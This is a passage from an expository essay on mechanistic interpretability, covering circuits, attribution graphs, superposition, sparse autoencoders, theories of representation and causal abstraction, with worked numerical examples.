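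They also left all the MLPs running, which is a bigger gap. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all those after the first destroyed the ability. The circuit therefore explains how heads pass information around but leaves part of the computation unexplained. This omission is worse than the missing hardware in Rabiza's sketches, because the MLPs are part of the network's own calculation.

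### Tracing a single answer through a larger model

An attention head can do unrelated things in different texts, so later work often uses smaller parts called features. These are patterns of activation that researchers can often label with a concept such as Texas. In 2025 a team at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another while a model produces one word.

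Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin by training a second network to imitate a model's MLPs with only a few features active at a time. Substituting this network for the MLPs gives a "replacement model". For a small 18-layer language model, the replacement predicted the same next word as the original on half of the test prompts. These excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

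For any one prompt, the researchers then add the remaining errors as extra terms and hold the attention heads' shares at the values they had in the original. The output now matches exactly, and the direct influence of a feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

A feature s contributes a(s) × w(s→t) to the input of a target feature t, where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection. For example, a feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2. The target's input is the sum of all such contributions. The full graph may have millions of connections, so researchers remove the weakest. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and lowers the share of behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes can still remain, and people group them by hand.

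The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas and then, together with features for "capital", to Austin. It also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

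An exact match of outputs doesn't guarantee that the replacement works by the same steps, so the researchers intervened on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing the features that favour naming a capital produced answers that weren't capitals. When the team replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a model that had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin would have no reason to change its answer. (Some effects on features in the earlier layers are less informative, because the way the team intervenes guarantees them.)

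Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured only a small fraction of what the model does. Because their method holds attention fixed, it shows what information moved between words but not why it moved. They also found that describing even a simple answer faithfully seems to need an overwhelmingly large graph. Still, someone with practice can often see the main mechanism within ten minutes and the overall picture within an hour or two, not counting follow-up tests.

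Other researchers have since extended the method beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that handles images and text, and still relies on human experts to extract the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces image generators and compares the graphs with ablations in the original models. The median rank correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69 for three models, where 1 means the graph puts the effects in exactly the right order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The graphs therefore get the relative importance of parts roughly right, with many errors.

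### Whether networks have separable parts

Taking a system apart is most useful when the pieces behave much the same on their own. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, called such systems nearly decomposable. Their parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. Suppose units 1 and 2 influence each other with a strength of 0.9, as do units 3 and 4, while influences between the pairs have a strength of 0.01. We can then predict the first pair's behaviour for some time while ignoring the second. If the strength between the pairs rises to 0.5, neither pair has much behaviour that we can describe separately.

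*Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (2025) explains that Simon expected complex things to have this structure because of how they form. The strongest interactions bind small pieces first, and weaker ones then join these into larger wholes. In Simon's parable, two watchmakers build watches of a thousand parts. One makes stable units of about ten parts each and loses little work when a telephone call interrupts him, while the other has to start the whole watch again.

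Nobody assembles a trained network this way. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once and does not directly favour weak connections between groups. The name circuit gives mixed evidence. It uses only 1.1% of the possible combinations of head and word position, which suggests much of the model is irrelevant to the task. But the backup heads change what they do when other heads fail, and the sets of heads that exposed the circuit's gaps included heads from more than one group.

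In the conference talk *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?*, Stein turns this kind of worry into a dilemma. Several authors hold that systems with a sufficiently complex structure resist decomposition, and neural networks appear to have such a structure. Either that appearance is wrong and networks can be decomposed, or mechanistic interpretability research doesn't provide genuine mechanistic explanations. Stein argues that the evidence counts against the first option and that central examples in the field support the second.

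This dispute is partly about what counts as an explanation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. The name circuit qualifies if an explanation only has to identify some organised parts and show by intervention what they contribute. If an explanation has to include every relevant part, then neither the name circuit nor most explanations in biology qualify.

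*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) offers the more substantial reply that mechanisms contain further mechanisms, and no level has a special claim to be the mechanistic one. It concludes that researchers shouldn't expect a network to have one true decomposition, and should judge each proposed decomposition by how well it helps them understand, predict and intervene. On this view, although single units and heads fail to work as separate parts, larger or more spread-out parts may still do so.

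This reply shows that Stein's conclusion doesn't follow from failures at one level, but not that some other level will work. Simon's own hierarchy also consists of nested levels. The parts don't have to interact weakly, since the chambers of a heart constantly affect one another, but people must be able to follow the interactions. People can do this for the curve detectors, but nobody has yet done it for three-quarters of the prompts in the Claude study.

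### The comparison with weather and minds

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) think the search for mechanisms is mostly a waste of effort. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule of air, and psychologists don't add up the contribution of every neuron. Neural networks are also complex systems with huge numbers of weak connections, so Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from patterns across many units. They point out that models often keep much of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers.

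Williams and colleagues deny that mechanistic research is reductionist in this sense, because higher-level mechanisms are no less real than lower-level ones. A meteorologist, for example, explains a thunderstorm by rising warm air, condensing water and falling rain, which are parts and activities, though much larger than molecules. As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which finds and adjusts patterns, spread across many units, that correspond to traits such as honesty. Kästner and Crook define mechanistic interpretability broadly enough to include this, so on their definition the two sides disagree less about method than it seems.

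The argument from size is harder to answer. Like Lillicrap and Kording, Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a large model has a short description, because if it did, a far smaller model would probably have worked as well. A shorter explanation also tends to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The curve detectors show that one ability can be explained without a short description of the whole model, but such an explanation can still leave out rare cases. When Wang and colleagues repeated both names in the prompt, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their explanation doesn't cover.

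Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticize the field's record. One technique for highlighting the important parts of an image gave nearly the same pictures after researchers set layers of the network to random values. A team at Google DeepMind spent months finding units involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, but those units did worse when the task's format changed slightly. These are fair criticisms of particular methods. The verdict that no finding has lasted is too harsh, since researchers still study the name circuit four years later. That doesn't make the circuit useful for safety.

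### How hard circuits are to find

Even if a network contains a small circuit for some behaviour, finding it may take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, expressed the search for circuits as a set of exact mathematical problems. One is to take a network M, an input x and a number u, and find a circuit C of at most u units that gives the same output as the network on x, so that C(x) = M(x).

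A set of 100 units has about 10³⁰ subsets, too many to try one by one. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no method can solve every case in a reasonable time unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Networks with few layers are no easier in general, and for many versions even finding an approximate answer is intractable.

The proofs concern worst-case networks and cover only multi-layer perceptrons, though these are also components of language models. Trained networks might be easier to analyze. Adolfi and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because experiments have already found circuits that match a model on the tested inputs but not on others. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses this problem with automated circuit discovery methods that have provable guarantees.

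Some more modest goals are feasible, such as finding a circuit that is sufficient for the behaviour and includes at least one unit it can't do without, even if others are superfluous. A researcher can find such a circuit by switching off units one after another until the output changes. The units still on just before the change form a sufficient circuit, which can't produce the same output without the last unit switched off.

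Williams and colleagues view mechanisms as nested, which allows researchers to work at a higher level, where there are also fewer parts to search. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP units but only 144 attention heads. Wang and colleagues also followed influences backwards instead of trying every combination.

A mechanism also doesn't have to be as small as possible. People can live with one kidney, so the smallest set of organs that cleans the blood contains only one, but an account of how a healthy body does it should mention both. Similarly, an account of the network should include the backup heads. But including all such parts makes a circuit harder to test for completeness, because the test covers every subset of the circuit. The 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could check only a sample.

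## Explaining a network by the features it represents

In the graph of how Claude completes the sentence about Dallas, one group of activation patterns is labeled "Texas". A label like this names a part by what it stands for, so we can explain the answer "Austin" in one sentence. But the explanation depends on the label being correct, and it is surprisingly hard to specify what that requires.

The word "feature" adds to the difficulty because it can refer to something inside the network or something outside it. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, Iwan Williams (2024) quotes a paper on image networks by Chris Olah and colleagues that uses the word both ways. The paper describes weights as connecting features to one another, which places features inside the network, but it also mentions "dog related features, including heads", which are outside it. To clear this up, Williams borrows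 a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is whatever does the representing, such as one unit's activation or a pattern across many units. The content is what it represents, such as snow. On a map, the ink is the vehicle and the territory is the content. In the wolf classifier, the vehicle is whichever activations do the representing, and the content may be wolves or only bright ground.

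### Three conditions for representing something

Machine-learning researchers often call any activation vector a representation, whatever it does. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes a stricter standard with three experimentally testable conditions drawn from the philosophy of cognitive science.

The activations must carry information about the property. To check this, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations, and test it on new inputs. Suppose the property Z is whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The probe's average loss gives a lower limit on the information:

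information about Z ≥ H(Z) − loss

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at the activations. If singular and plural are equally common, H(Z) is one bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number. But carrying information about something is not enough to represent it, since even smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* discusses a network that other researchers trained on moves from the board game Othello. Probes could read the position of the pieces from its activations, but this alone doesn't show that the network uses the position to select a move.

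The network must therefore also use the information. Harding's test is to remove it and see whether the output gets worse as expected. BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, should give "waves" a higher probability than "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us". Without information about whether the subject is singular or plural, it should give the two about the same probability. If it predicted "waved" instead, the removal would have disturbed something else. The same activations may also carry the sentence's grammatical structure, and damaging that could cause errors too. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions after the removal as before, though researchers can check only the properties they think of.

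Finally, the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding imagines that BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects this is because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher patches the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun, changes nothing else, and checks whether BERT now accepts the sentence. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this condition, arguing that neither representing nor misrepresenting a property explains anything by itself. It also objects that Harding's account makes representation relative to a task. The patching experiment is still worth running to explain a mistake, whichever side is right.

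### What theories of content add

All three tests begin with a property that a researcher has chosen, and a different property that nearly always accompanies it might pass them too. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, discusses a network that learned to recognise airfields and hangars. Researchers labelled one of its units "airplane" because the parts of the pictures that activated the unit matched the regions another program had marked as airplanes. Räz points out that the network may instead respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. The other program also had a fixed list of labels, and if the right one wasn't on the list, the best match would still be wrong.

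Philosophers have tried to say what settles such cases. Shea thinks content depends on the relations with the world, such as correlations, that a system's internal processes exploit to perform a task. Learning can establish what that task is. Karen Neander thinks content depends on what the mechanism producing the pattern has the function of responding to. Her favourite example is a toad that snaps at anything small, dark and moving. In the toad's pond this is usually food, but Neander thinks the toad's brain represents a small, dark, moving thing.

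The two approaches can differ on what an activation in the wolf classifier represents. Suppose the activation rises when the ground is bright. On Neander's approach, it represents bright ground, so it is correct for a husky in snow, and the error is in using brightness to identify wolves. On Shea's approach, one could argue that it represents wolves, because its correlation with wolves explains why the classifier did well on the training photos. If so, the activation misrepresents a husky in snow as a wolf. The same causes and effects in the network fit both approaches, but the approaches differ on what counts as an internal error, and so on whether a repair should target the activation or how later steps use it.

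### More properties than dimensions

It would be most convenient if a single unit represented each feature. The curve detectors come close to this, but such units seem to be rare in language models. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a unit in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

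Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offer an explanation. In superposition, a network stores more properties than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap. Two units, for example, have room for only two perpendicular directions, but three properties fit if their directions form a triangle:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first property is present, with strength 1, the activations are (1, 0). To read off a property, the next layer multiplies the activations by the numbers in that property's direction and adds the results. This gives 1 for the first property and −0.5 for each of the others. Replacing negative numbers with zero, as many units do, leaves 1, 0 and 0, the correct strengths. Neither of the original two units corresponds to a single property, because the first responds to all three and the second to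 two.

The price is interference. If the first two properties are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both properties appear at half their true strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel out and nothing is left. The general formula, ignoring any constant offset, is

readings = ReLU(WᵀW f)

where f lists the strengths of the properties, W has the directions as its columns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix WᵀW, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls the interference matrix, has 1s on its diagonal here and −0.5 everywhere else.

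The arrangement works well when the properties are rare. If each is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only 0.7%. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, in a pentagon. Large networks have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far results from such small networks carry over to real ones.

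### Sparse autoencoders

If a network uses superposition, researchers have to find the directions before they can ask what each one represents. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For a layer of 512 units, they found more than 4,000 directions. The reconstruction is

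x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the activation vector, b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the i-th direction in the dictionary, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that direction is active, which is never negative. Training adjusts the dictionary to reduce a loss such as

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term measures the error, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Some newer versions do without the penalty and simply keep the strongest few directions for each input.

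The penalty is necessary because the same vector can be written as a sum of dictionary directions in many ways. In the triangle above, the vector (1, 0) equals d₁, but it also equals 2d₁ + d₂ + d₃. The activities add up to 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the penalty favors the first. This is the right choice only if properties are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. If an input contained all three properties, with strengths 2, 1 and 1, the autoencoder would detect only one of them.

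The formula also assumes what researchers call the linear representation hypothesis, which is that each property has its own direction, that a stronger presence means a longer step in that direction, and that the steps add up. Part of the evidence comes from older networks that turn words into vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage and colleagues add that a layer mostly multiplies and adds, so a single layer can detect a property that has a direction. A weak version of the hypothesis holds only that many properties have directions. The strong version, that a network represents everything this way, goes well beyond this evidence.

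### Dictionaries of different sizes

What researchers find depends partly on how many directions they choose to give a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one direction for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, but a larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded text. This "feature splitting" may be harmless, since the larger dictionary may only be drawing finer distinctions, as a longer field guide does among birds.

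Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found a more serious problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. To test for completeness, they trained eight dictionaries, with between 768 and 98,304 directions, on one layer of GPT-2 small, and inserted directions from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Adding directions with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Adding closer matches tended to make the reconstructions worse, because the dictionary then counted the same thing twice.

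Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first to test whether the units could be divided. A direction for Einstein split into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The loss favours such compounds. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. A dictionary with six directions needs two of them to represent a blue square, whereas one with nine can use a single "blue square" direction and incur a smaller penalty. The larger dictionary scores better but matches the network's own representation less closely. The researchers recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist at all.

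### Dictionaries from different random starts

If an autoencoder discovers units that are already in the network, its random initial weights should not affect which units it finds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the initial weights. They then matched the directions in one autoencoder with those in the other to maximize the total similarity. They counted a direction as shared if its encoder weights, which detect it, and its decoder weights, which write it, both had the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

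The two dictionaries shared 42% of their directions for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, which is about fifty times larger. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the directions in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. At least one of these unshared directions was meaningful. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted well which texts would activate it. Autoencoders with the penalty in the formula above agreed more often than those that keep only the strongest directions. Larger dictionaries agreed less, although one would expect them to agree more if they were converging on a true list.

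*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 96 dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 and a looser rule for counting a match. On average, a direction reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most directions were either stable, reappearing in nearly every run, or unstable, reappearing in hardly any. Switching off a set of stable directions damaged the model's predictions much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. The unstable directions often responded to punctuation or fragments of words.

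However, the unstable directions together occupied much the same region of the activation space in each run. The dictionaries seem to have divided that region differently. If so, the region would be a property of the network, and the individual directions would be partly a product of the method.

### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

A direction with a clear meaning does not necessarily reveal something the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained dictionaries on the ordinary models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread.

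For each dictionary, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 directions. It then judged, from a description alone, whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the direction. In many cases the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, particularly the large ones. Scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers replaced each word with fresh random noise. One possible explanation is that text itself combines many elements that each occur rarely, and that even a random network preserves this structure.

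A good description of a direction is therefore not evidence that training produced that direction. But in the trained models' dictionaries, directions from later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract content, while those from random copies remained tied to one word or a few. The study casts more doubt on the usual score than on the dictionaries.

### Steering, and representations that curve

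Intervening on the network is a better test. When Bricken and colleagues turned up the base64 direction in their small model, it wrote base64, and when they turned up a direction for Arabic script, it wrote Arabic. Lindsey and colleagues replaced Claude's Texas features with California ones, and it answered "Sacramento". The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that physicists are justified in believing in electrons because they can use them to affect other things, and realists about features can argue the same way. Harding's condition of use also supports this kind of test. A dictionary for a random network can't pass it, because the network writes nothing sensible.

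However, successful steering shows only that the network uses a direction similar to the one added, not that it uses that exact direction. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.7, adding 10 units of one moves the activations 7 units along the other, which may be enough to change the output.

Steering with single directions also often works poorly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) think this is because many representations are curved. Engels and colleagues had already found the days of the week arranged in a circle in language models' activations. Bhalla and colleagues put different days, ages, temperatures and colours into fixed sentences, gave these to Llama 3.1 8B and plotted the activations. The activations for related values lay next to each other on smooth curves and surfaces. When the team gradually moved the activations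 from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, the model's answers also changed gradually, so the arrangement affects behaviour.

A circle needs two dimensions, and no pair of axes through it is more natural than any other. An autoencoder could represent all the days with one small group of directions, or it could give each day its own. The dictionaries that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama fell between these two, using many partly redundant directions for different stretches of each curve. Among the directions for calendar years, some were active for years with the same last digit, and others for years in the same decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of temperature, where one direction responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. Someone who looked at only one of these directions might not realise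 that both belong to the same scale.

This would explain several earlier results. Different random starts could divide the same curve in different places, and a push along one straight direction could take the activations off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues keep part of the linear hypothesis. They still model an activation vector as a sum of contributions from different concepts, but they no longer assume that each contribution lies along a line. They also warn that grouping directions afterwards to recover the curves is unreliable, because many directions respond to a mixture of things.

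### Realists, instrumentalists and a mixed view

Realists hold that a network has its own features and that a good enough dictionary would list them. Paulo and Belrose attribute part of the interest in autoencoders to the hope of listing every feature in a model and using the list to verify, for example, that the model will never lie. Such a guarantee requires what might be called the strong feature hypothesis, that everything a network represents has its own direction and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand.

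There are good reasons to doubt this. It is unclear what a complete list would contain, since "dog" could be one property or a collection of breeds, and "greyhound" is as good a concept as "dog". Some internal variables, such as a counter of how often a step has been repeated, may also have no meaning in terms of the input or the output. And a system can act on knowledge that no part of it explicitly represents, which Daniel Dennett called tacit representation. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may prefer a move because it has searched many continuations, even though no activation represents why the move is better.

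Realists can answer some of these objections. Elhage and colleagues allow for features that people don't understand, so the counter could still have a direction, although looking at example texts would be a poor way to work out its function. Tacit knowledge is harder to accommodate. Whatever one layer passes to the next has to be in the activations in some form, but the rule that turns one result into another may exist only in the weights, and a dictionary of activations would not include it. A partial list of features can still be useful. Finding a direction that the network uses to represent deception would be informative even if thousands of others were missing, though failing to find one would be weak evidence that none exists.

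Instrumentalists treat a dictionary as a convenient way to divide up the activations, without claiming that the network itself divides them that way. Paulo and Belrose take this view of their results and call the features a "pragmatically useful decomposition". Williams and colleagues see no need to treat feature splitting as an anomaly, since they don't expect a single true decomposition. This view fits the results on dictionary size and the orphan directions. It is harder to reconcile with the directions that came back in nearly all of the 96 runs and contributed most, because independent runs would have no reason to agree if every division were equally good.

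The evidence fits a mixed view better. Some properties seem to have their own directions, others share a region or a curve that has no unique set of directions, and some of what the network has learned may not be in the activations. The stability tests alone can't distinguish these cases, because a stable direction could still be a compound like "blue square" if training pushes every autoencoder to form it. Harding's experiments and steering provide a separate check on whether the network uses what the direction appears to represent.

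Even a correct label for a feature may not explain much. Saying that a network recognises Arabic with an "Arabic feature" hardly explains how it does so. The feature might respond to the letters of the alphabet or to Arabic grammar, and these would respond differently to Persian text, which uses a version of the same script. To learn which the feature responds to, a researcher has to find out how the earlier layers compute it.

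## Explaining a network by the algorithm it carries out

An algorithm lists the steps from input to output that a label like "Arabic" leaves out. In *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand.

The trouble is that different algorithms can produce the same outputs. One task, for example, is to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Two squares beside two circles count as "same" because both pairs match, and a square and a circle beside a star and a triangle count as "same" because neither pair matches. A matching pair beside a mismatched one counts as "different". If there are only two kinds of object, coded 0 and 1, the obvious algorithm compares the first object with the second and the third with the fourth, then compares the two results.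 But comparing the first with the third and the second with the fourth, then comparing those results, also gives the right answer for all 16 inputs. So does checking whether the number of 1s is even.

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) use Ayonrinde and Jaburi's distinction between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the network's. All three algorithms have behavioural faithfulness for any network that solves the task, but we still need to say when their steps match the network's.

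### Matching responses to matching interventions

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat the network and the algorithm as two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables plus a function for each that computes its value from other variables. A network's variables are its inputs, activations and outputs. The obvious algorithm for the pairs has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, two intermediate results and an answer:

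B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 ("same") if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

Researchers can intervene on either model and compute everything downstream. The algorithm describes the network if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the low-level model (the network), H is the high-level model (the algorithm), i is an intervention on the network, and Run computes the values of all the variables. The alignment map τ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the intervention. One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and run the algorithm. If both routes give the same values for every intervention under consideration, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This applies Woodward's interventionist idea to two models at once, since they must match on what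 would happen if intermediate steps were changed, not only on their outputs.

The simplest alignment maps sort the network's units into groups, pair each group with one variable of the algorithm, and ignore the units left over. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a small hand-built network for the pairs task. Its first hidden layer takes differences between neighbouring inputs (ReLU, as before, replaces negative numbers with zero):

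h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The second hidden layer and the output are

g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

g₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), g₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄)

The answer is "same" if y is 0 and "different" if y is positive. Together, h₁ and h₂ encode whether the first two objects match, which no single unit does. Both units are zero when the objects match, and exactly one is positive when the objects differ. The alignment map therefore sets B₁ to 1 if h₁ = h₂, B₂ to 1 if h₃ = h₄, and C to 1 if y = 0. Nothing in the algorithm corresponds to the second hidden layer.

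| Input | h₁ to h₄ | g₁ to g₄ | y | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | ReLU(−1.98) = 0, "same" | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0, "same" |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, "different" | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1, "different" |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, "same" | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 1, "same" |
| (1, 1, 0, 0), with h₁ and h₂ from (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, "different" | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1, "different" |

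The last row shows an interchange intervention, the same swap of internal states as in activation patching. The base input is (1, 1, 0, 0), where both pairs match. The source input, (1, 0, 0, 0), supplies the values h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. The corresponding step in the algorithm is to copy B₁ = 0 from the source. The network's answer and the algorithm's answer both switch from "same" to "different".

The same experiment counts against the algorithm that compares the first object with the third. Those two objects differ from each other in both the base input and the source input, so copying the result of the comparison across would change nothing, and the answer would stay "same". No unit in the first hidden layer can hold this comparison, because the whole layer is at zero both for (1, 1, 0, 0), where the first and third objects differ, and for (0, 0, 0, 0), where they match.

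Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. When objects are coded 0 and 1, it is 100% here for the obvious algorithm, because y depends only on whether each pair matches. With other codes, the weights of −0.99 also matter. On the input (7, 3, 2, 1), the pairs differ by 4 and by 1, so g₁ + g₂ is 3, and subtracting 0.99 × 5 brings y down to 0, the right answer. On (1000, 0, 1, 0), the same arithmetic gives 999 − 990.99 = 8.01, and the network wrongly outputs "different". So even a hand-built network may carry out an algorithm only over a certain range of inputs.

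### Rotating the activations first

Networks that learn from examples seldom keep their variables in separate groups of units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show what goes wrong with a network of two hidden units that outputs "true" only if both its inputs are 1:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

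output "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

The network gets all four cases right, and one would expect h₁ to hold the first input and h₂ the second. The base input (0, 1) gives activations (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). If h₁ holds the first input, copying its value from the source to the base should change the answer to "true". But copying it gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, and the answer stays "false".

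The weights in this network rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. If we rotate the activations back, the base becomes (0, 1) again and the source (1, 1). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (1, 1). Rotating that forward gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, so the output is "true", as the algorithm requires. The network does represent both variables, but each is spread over both units.

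Geiger, Harding and Icard call this kind of redescription a translation. It replaces the network's variables with others that carry exactly the same information. On their full account, a network implements an algorithm if a suitable translation, followed by grouping, turns the network into the algorithm.

For bigger networks nobody can guess the rotation, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues find it by gradient descent. Their method is distributed alignment search:

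1. The researchers propose an algorithm, and pick a layer and the number of dimensions for each of the algorithm's variables.
2. They run the network on a base input and a source input and rotate both sets of activations.
3. They replace the chosen dimensions of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. They compare its output with the algorithm's output under the matching intervention, and adjust the rotation to reduce the mismatch.

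Only the rotation changes, while the network's weights stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the procedure as activation patching in a transformed basis.

The team tried it on the pairs task. David Premack introduced a version of this task in 1983 to test whether animals can recognise a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees have succeeded at it, but pigeons have not. Some psychologists argued that the task requires symbols and that neural networks would never generalise correctly on it. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the task, using random vectors as the objects, and it answered perfectly on vectors that were not in its training data.

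In the first layer, the search found a rotation with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 1.00 for the obvious algorithm. Without rotation, the best groups of units found reached 0.60, and the unrotated alignment closest to the learned one reached 0.73, where chance is about 0.50. The team also tested an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and leaves all the comparing to the end. Its interchange-intervention accuracy in the first layer was never above 0.52. So this network does compare within pairs, which could not have been learned from its outputs alone because both algorithms solve the task equally well.

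However, a perfect score can leave doubt about what the variable is. The same team studied BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. A natural algorithm checks whether one word implies the other, then reverses the verdict if there is a "not". The search scored 1.00 for this algorithm in BERT's ninth layer. But the researchers could split the dimensions for "taxi implies car" almost perfectly into one part for "taxi" and another for "car". BERT had stored both words there but had not necessarily worked out whether one implies the other. In the pairs network, the researchers could not split the dimensions for "the first pair matches" in this way.

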